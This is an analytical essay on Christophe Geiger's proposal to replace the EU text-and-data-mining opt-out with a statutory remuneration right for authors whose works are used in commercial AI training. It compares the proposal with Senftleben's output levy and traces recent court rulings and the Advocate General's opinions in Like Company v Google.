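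In his 2024 article, Geiger writes that he and his co-authors had earlier proposed replacing Article 4's opt-out with a statutory payment for commercial mining by businesses such as brokers who run searches for paying customers. He cites page 838 of *Text and Data Mining in the Proposed Copyright Reform* (2018), the journal version of the study. But that version appeared before the EU adopted Article 4, and its abstract concerns the Commission's proposal, which had no opt-out to replace. The payment idea therefore probably began as a way to open mining to businesses, and Geiger later presented it as a replacement for the opt-out.

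The abstract does not mention payment, and the three authors had not asked for any when they discussed mining in 2017. They had no fundamental objection to paying right holders for teaching uses, but they preferred the term "remuneration" because "compensation" suggests that a lawful use has caused harm.

Geiger cites the 2021 essay on payment in machine learning in particular. Its abstract and opening pages are about the freedom to mine and present copyright mainly as an obstacle to AI developers. Authors' pay became central to his argument only once AI systems were producing texts and pictures that could compete with the works they had been trained on.

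## The proposal to pay authors when AI is trained on their works

In *The Forgotten Creator* (2024), which went online in November 2023, Geiger and Vincenzo Iaia proposed a statutory licence for machine learning, which would let developers use works without permission as long as they pay. They presented it as a compromise between AI companies, which wanted to train freely on as much material as possible, and copyright holders, who wanted control over that use. Geiger's 2024 article on a human rights-friendly framework makes the same proposal as part of a wider argument about what copyright is for once machines can write and paint.

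### From human rights to payment

Geiger's argument starts from the premise that only human beings can claim human rights, which excludes both machines and the companies that run them. He also holds that the wish to recover an investment in AI is not a fundamental right.

However, people do have rights to science, culture and artistic expression, and some want to use AI. The artist Refik Anadol and his team trained a system on the archives of the Museum of Modern Art in New York and other public sources, and used it to make a constantly changing audiovisual work that the museum later acquired. Geiger derives a right to train AI from uses like this. The right is stronger when the purpose is scientific research. A company selling a picture generator benefits from the right only indirectly, because its product may help somebody create.

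Authors also have a human right to the protection of their material interests. Geiger concludes that anyone who uses a work commercially owes its author fair pay, unless a competing right justifies free use, as it may in political debate or news reporting.

A publisher could accept all of this and still want to keep the opt-out in Article 4(3) of the CDSM Directive, because a licence between the publisher and the developer could also provide the payment if the author's contract guaranteed her a share. Geiger's human rights argument therefore supports paying authors, but his case for replacing the opt-out depends on his practical objections to licensing.

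### The trouble with opting out

In October 2023 SACEM, the main French collective management organisation for music, announced that it would opt out on behalf of all its 200,000 members. Geiger expected others to do the same and then sell licences. A developer needing an immense number of works would face what he called a "licensing nightmare". Start-ups, unlike the technology giants, could not afford the licences. Developers would also have to check whether each opt-out was valid, and whether the author or the company holding her rights was entitled to make it.

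The fees might not reach authors, because publishers and producers control most of the licences and an author who wanted a share would have to renegotiate her contract. In a talk on 16 June 2025, summarised by Infojustice, Geiger called the EU exception "bizarre" and argued that it leads back to licensing schemes in which authors have too little bargaining power to benefit.

### How payment would work

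Geiger proposes giving authors a statutory right to remuneration when their works are used in commercial AI training. He suggests making collective management mandatory, so that developers would pay a few organisations instead of having to find each author. To keep the rates from shutting out start-ups, he wants them closely monitored, preferably by an independent EU copyright institution, which does not yet exist. Rates could depend on the purpose of the training and on how much income the original creator stands to lose.

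Famous artists could end up with most of the money, since many users ask AI to imitate them. Geiger and Iaia acknowledged this risk in *Generative AI, Digital Constitutionalism and Copyright*, a summary on a Wolters Kluwer blog. They called for empirical studies and expected redistribution to give lesser-known creators some of the income.

They model the proposal on the private copying levy. Germany introduced the first one in 1965 because authors could not monitor what people copied at home. According to the surveys Geiger cites, such levies raised an average of about €600 million a year in 31 countries between 2007 and 2015, and €1,046 million worldwide in 2018, including €1,019.4 million in Europe.

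Europe can evidently run a large collection system, but these sums are a poor guide to what a novelist would earn from AI. They include the share of producers and other right holders, whereas Geiger wants the AI money to go only to authors. The equal split between authors and producers that he mentioned favourably in June 2025 would give authors only half. Distributing the money could also be difficult, because the summary of training content that the EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish may not be detailed enough to show whose novels they used.

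### Illustration: one novel under both systems

Suppose a novelist has assigned her rights to a publisher, and an AI company with lawful access to the book wants to train a commercial writing tool on it.

| | Opt-out | Geiger's scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Who can refuse? | Probably the publisher | Nobody on economic grounds; the novelist in rare cases on moral grounds |
| Who negotiates? | The publisher with the AI company, then the novelist with the publisher | A collective management organisation, with independent monitoring of the rate |
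| Who gets the money? | The publisher; the novelist only if her contract gives her a share | The novelist, through the organisation |

If the publisher never opts out, the company trains on the novel without paying the publisher or the novelist. Geiger's scheme is clearly better for the novelist in that case. It is worse for her if she wants to keep the book away from AI and her publisher agrees. The publisher does badly under the scheme in every case, because it can't refuse the training or collect any payment, so publishers have good reason to oppose it.

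### Moral objections, and copyright in AI output

Geiger would still let authors refuse, on moral grounds and in limited circumstances, to have their works used for training. In his view, the weaker the fundamental rights case for training a system, the stronger an author's moral objection to it. A novelist could object to a company training a system to write racist stories, since that purpose has little or no claim to protection as science or art. In *Towards a statutory remuneration right for GenAI training for commercial purposes*, a talk in Munich on 13 November, Geiger (2025) extended the idea to training that harms the integrity of information. He also asked whether authors could demand credit for extracts that a system reproduces.

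This works best for a system with one purpose. When a developer collects novels to train a chatbot, nobody knows whether users will ask it for a racist pamphlet or a school play. An objection to the finished pamphlet would be much easier to judge, and Geiger compares that case to an ordinary moral rights violation, especially where the original work is recognisable.

His focus on human authors also makes him cautious about copyright in AI output. He would protect a work only if human creativity predominated and the machine served as a tool, and the person claiming copyright would have to prove it. He was alarmed when the Beijing Internet Court, in November 2023, granted copyright in an AI image to a user who had chosen the prompts and settings. AI can produce enormous numbers of works, and if they were all copyrighted, human creators might have little left that they were free to use.

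Supporters of protection for AI output usually argue that it would encourage investment. Geiger responds by pointing to the EU's special right for database makers, which legislators created for a similar reason. In later evaluations, the Commission could not establish that the right had led to more databases, but once such a right exists it is almost impossible to repeal. He suggests that legislators exclude raw AI output "as such" from copyright, in the same way that European patent law excludes computer programs.

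### Senftleben's levy on output

In *Generative AI and Author Remuneration*, Martin Senftleben predicts that authors in fields from journalism to music will lose income as machines replace them. In response, he proposes a levy on the literary and artistic output of generative systems rather than on their training. Every company offering such a system in the EU would pay, wherever it trained the system. A charge on training could put European developers at a disadvantage.

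Geiger agrees with the aim but prefers to charge for training, for three reasons:

- A paid exception would settle whether training is legal, which start-ups in particular need to know.
- Europe already has paid exceptions, along with collective management organisations and case law on how to distribute the money.
- Senftleben draws on the *domaine public payant*, a charge for using works that are no longer in copyright, and defenders of the public domain may reject the idea.

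The first reason is a good one, but Geiger also tied it to a guess about how American courts would rule. He argued in 2024 that if they decided training was not fair use, EU developers would have the advantage, since paying a fixed charge is easier than clearing every right. In June 2025 two federal judges in California instead accepted fair use defences from Anthropic and Meta, although a judge in Delaware had rejected one from a legal search company in February. If developers can train for free in the United States, a European charge would put EU developers at the disadvantage Senftleben warned about. Geiger acknowledged in Munich that the output levy has an advantage when training takes place outside the EU.

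The private copying precedent does not settle the matter in Geiger's favour either, because that levy applies to discs and devices sold in a country, wherever they were made, and in this respect is closer to Senftleben's plan. The objection about the public domain is a prediction about politics, and Senftleben could still justify his levy on other grounds. In *Win-Win*, Senftleben (2025) also set out to remove copyright obstacles to training while securing pay for authors, so he and Geiger differ mainly over what to charge for.

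### Consent, or free training

Many right holders want to decide for themselves whether developers may use their works. Licensing can bring in substantial sums, as in OpenAI's deals with the *Financial Times*, News Corp and Shutterstock. In September 2025 the parties to one of the Californian cases announced a settlement of $1.5 billion, more than private copying levies raised worldwide in 2018. But that case is limited evidence for licensing, because the judge had accepted the training as fair and objected to the company's use of pirated books.

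Licences also leave many authors out. Wolters Kluwer's *Are the European TDM Exceptions Applicable to GenAI Training?* notes that a system trained on open material and a few licensed collections may still imitate a broad range of works. Authors without a licensing deal can then lose business to the system and receive nothing. Geiger's scheme would at least pay more of them. Those whose works the developer never used would have no obvious claim under it, though Senftleben's levy could pay them too.

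The proposal also faces a legal objection based on the three-step test. The IPKat's *TDM exceptions (not just the three-step test) don't allow all unlicensed AI* (2025) takes the strict, step-by-step view of the test. On that view, payment cannot save the exception if unlicensed training conflicts with normal exploitation, whereas on Geiger's reading payment can help it survive. A court that took the stricter view might strike down both his scheme and the free exception it was meant to replace.

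Payment would not satisfy an author who does not want to help build a machine that writes novels. Under the proposal, she could refuse only if the system's purpose were offensive or otherwise harmful. Geiger can reply that the opt-out often leaves the decision to her publisher, but legislators could give that decision to her.

Others think companies should not have to pay authors to train AI on their works. Since its 2018 reform, Japan has allowed commercial data analysis without permission or payment, as long as the purpose is not to enjoy the works, and several American scholars regard training as fair use. One argument is that a company should owe no fee because a human novelist owes none to the writers she has learned from. Geiger's answer is based on his view that human rights protect human creators and not machines. He also argues, citing the German Constitutional Court, that the public's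 interest in access to a work does not entitle it to free access.

### The debate in 2025 and 2026

EU legislators have so far relied on the opt-out. The Commission said in March 2023 that the existing exceptions balanced the interests of right holders and developers, and the AI Act of 2024 requires developers of general-purpose models to respect right holders' opt-outs.

In his Munich talk, Geiger proposed broadening the research exception in Article 3 and replacing the Article 4 opt-out with payment and a limited moral right to object. Two days earlier, a Munich court had ruled against OpenAI in a case brought by GEMA, the German music rights organisation. The court held that a model's memorisation of song lyrics involved copying that the mining exception did not cover. The week before, the High Court in London had found no reproduction of Getty's pictures in Getty's case against Stability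 AI. Geiger used the contrast between the two rulings to argue for an EU-wide rule. He added that right holders could still sue over output that copied their works, because his scheme would legalise only the training.

The European Copyright Society (2025) had moved in a similar direction in February, when it asked the Commission to look for the best way of paying for AI uses, including "remuneration rights or other compensation mechanisms". Geiger belongs to the Society, but the opinion does not show that he persuaded his colleagues. The Society's opinions express the views of a majority of members, and this one left the choice of mechanism open.

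The main test of the current law is *Like Company v Google*, the first case on generative AI to reach the EU's Court of Justice. A Hungarian publisher sued over answers from Google's Gemini chatbot, including a summary of an article about a singer who wanted to bring dolphins to Lake Balaton. The Hungarian court asked, among other things, whether training a model copies works and whether Article 4 permits it. The *Comment of the European Copyright Society on the request for preliminary ruling* warned against pushing Europe into a licensing economy that would leave creators' consent and the distribution of revenue unresolved. Geiger shares the concern about revenue, but under his proposal creators would lose most of their control over whether AI is trained on their works.

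Geiger also wrote about the case, with five other scholars and funding from Google, the defendant. In *Preserving balance in the EU digital single market* (Bonadio, Frosio and colleagues, 2026), they argued that training is not reproduction as such, because a model encodes statistical patterns and does not fix protected expression. They thought that if the Court disagreed, Article 4 would still permit training wherever right holders had not validly opted out. They insisted that creators must receive adequate pay and supported proposals such as collective management and statutory remuneration.

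These views are compatible, since the article is mostly about what the law is and Geiger's proposal is about what it should be. But the first argument causes a problem for his remuneration right, which is supposed to compensate authors for an exception to their exclusive right. If training falls outside that exclusive right, it needs no exception, and the payment needs another legal basis. Geiger could appeal directly to authors' human rights, but he would lose some of the support he draws from Europe's existing paid exceptions.

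Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, who advises the Court of Justice of the European Union, gave his opinion on 3 November 2026. He considered the questions about training hypothetical because nothing showed that Google had trained Gemini on the publisher's articles. According to the Court's *Comunicado de prensa n.º 155/26* (2026), he answered them anyway and concluded that the mining exception generally allows training without permission. Publishers can still opt out, as Rijo explains in *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* (2026). The press release mentions no payment to authors for training.

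Szpunar (2026), in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, differs from Geiger and his co-authors in finding that training involves reproduction. A future remuneration right could attach to that reproduction. But he also thinks the current exception already passes the three-step test. If the Court agrees, legislators could still add a payment, but the test would give them no reason to. Szpunar cautions that some of his views on the hypothetical questions are provisional.

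Schrepel (2026), in *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes*, objects that the opinion assumes publishers can bargain, when no competition authority has found that they can. Geiger complains that authors cannot bargain with publishers. If both are right, the opt-out would bring authors even less than Geiger feared.

A second opinion by Szpunar, on 19 November, concerns a payment right much like Geiger's, though the case is not about AI. Belgium gave authors and performers who had assigned their rights a claim to payment from streaming and content-sharing services. They cannot waive it, and collective management organisations exercise it for them. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Press release No 168/26* (2026) reports his view that EU law does not rule out such a right in principle, though he found some of the Belgian rules unlawful. He also thought right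 holders must remain free to allow the use of their works without charge. Geiger's scheme might need a similar provision for authors willing to let developers train on their books for free.

Neither opinion binds the Court. Digital Policy Alert's *Lawsuit on unauthorised use of press publications in AI chatbot outputs* still listed *Like Company* as under deliberation in late November 2026.
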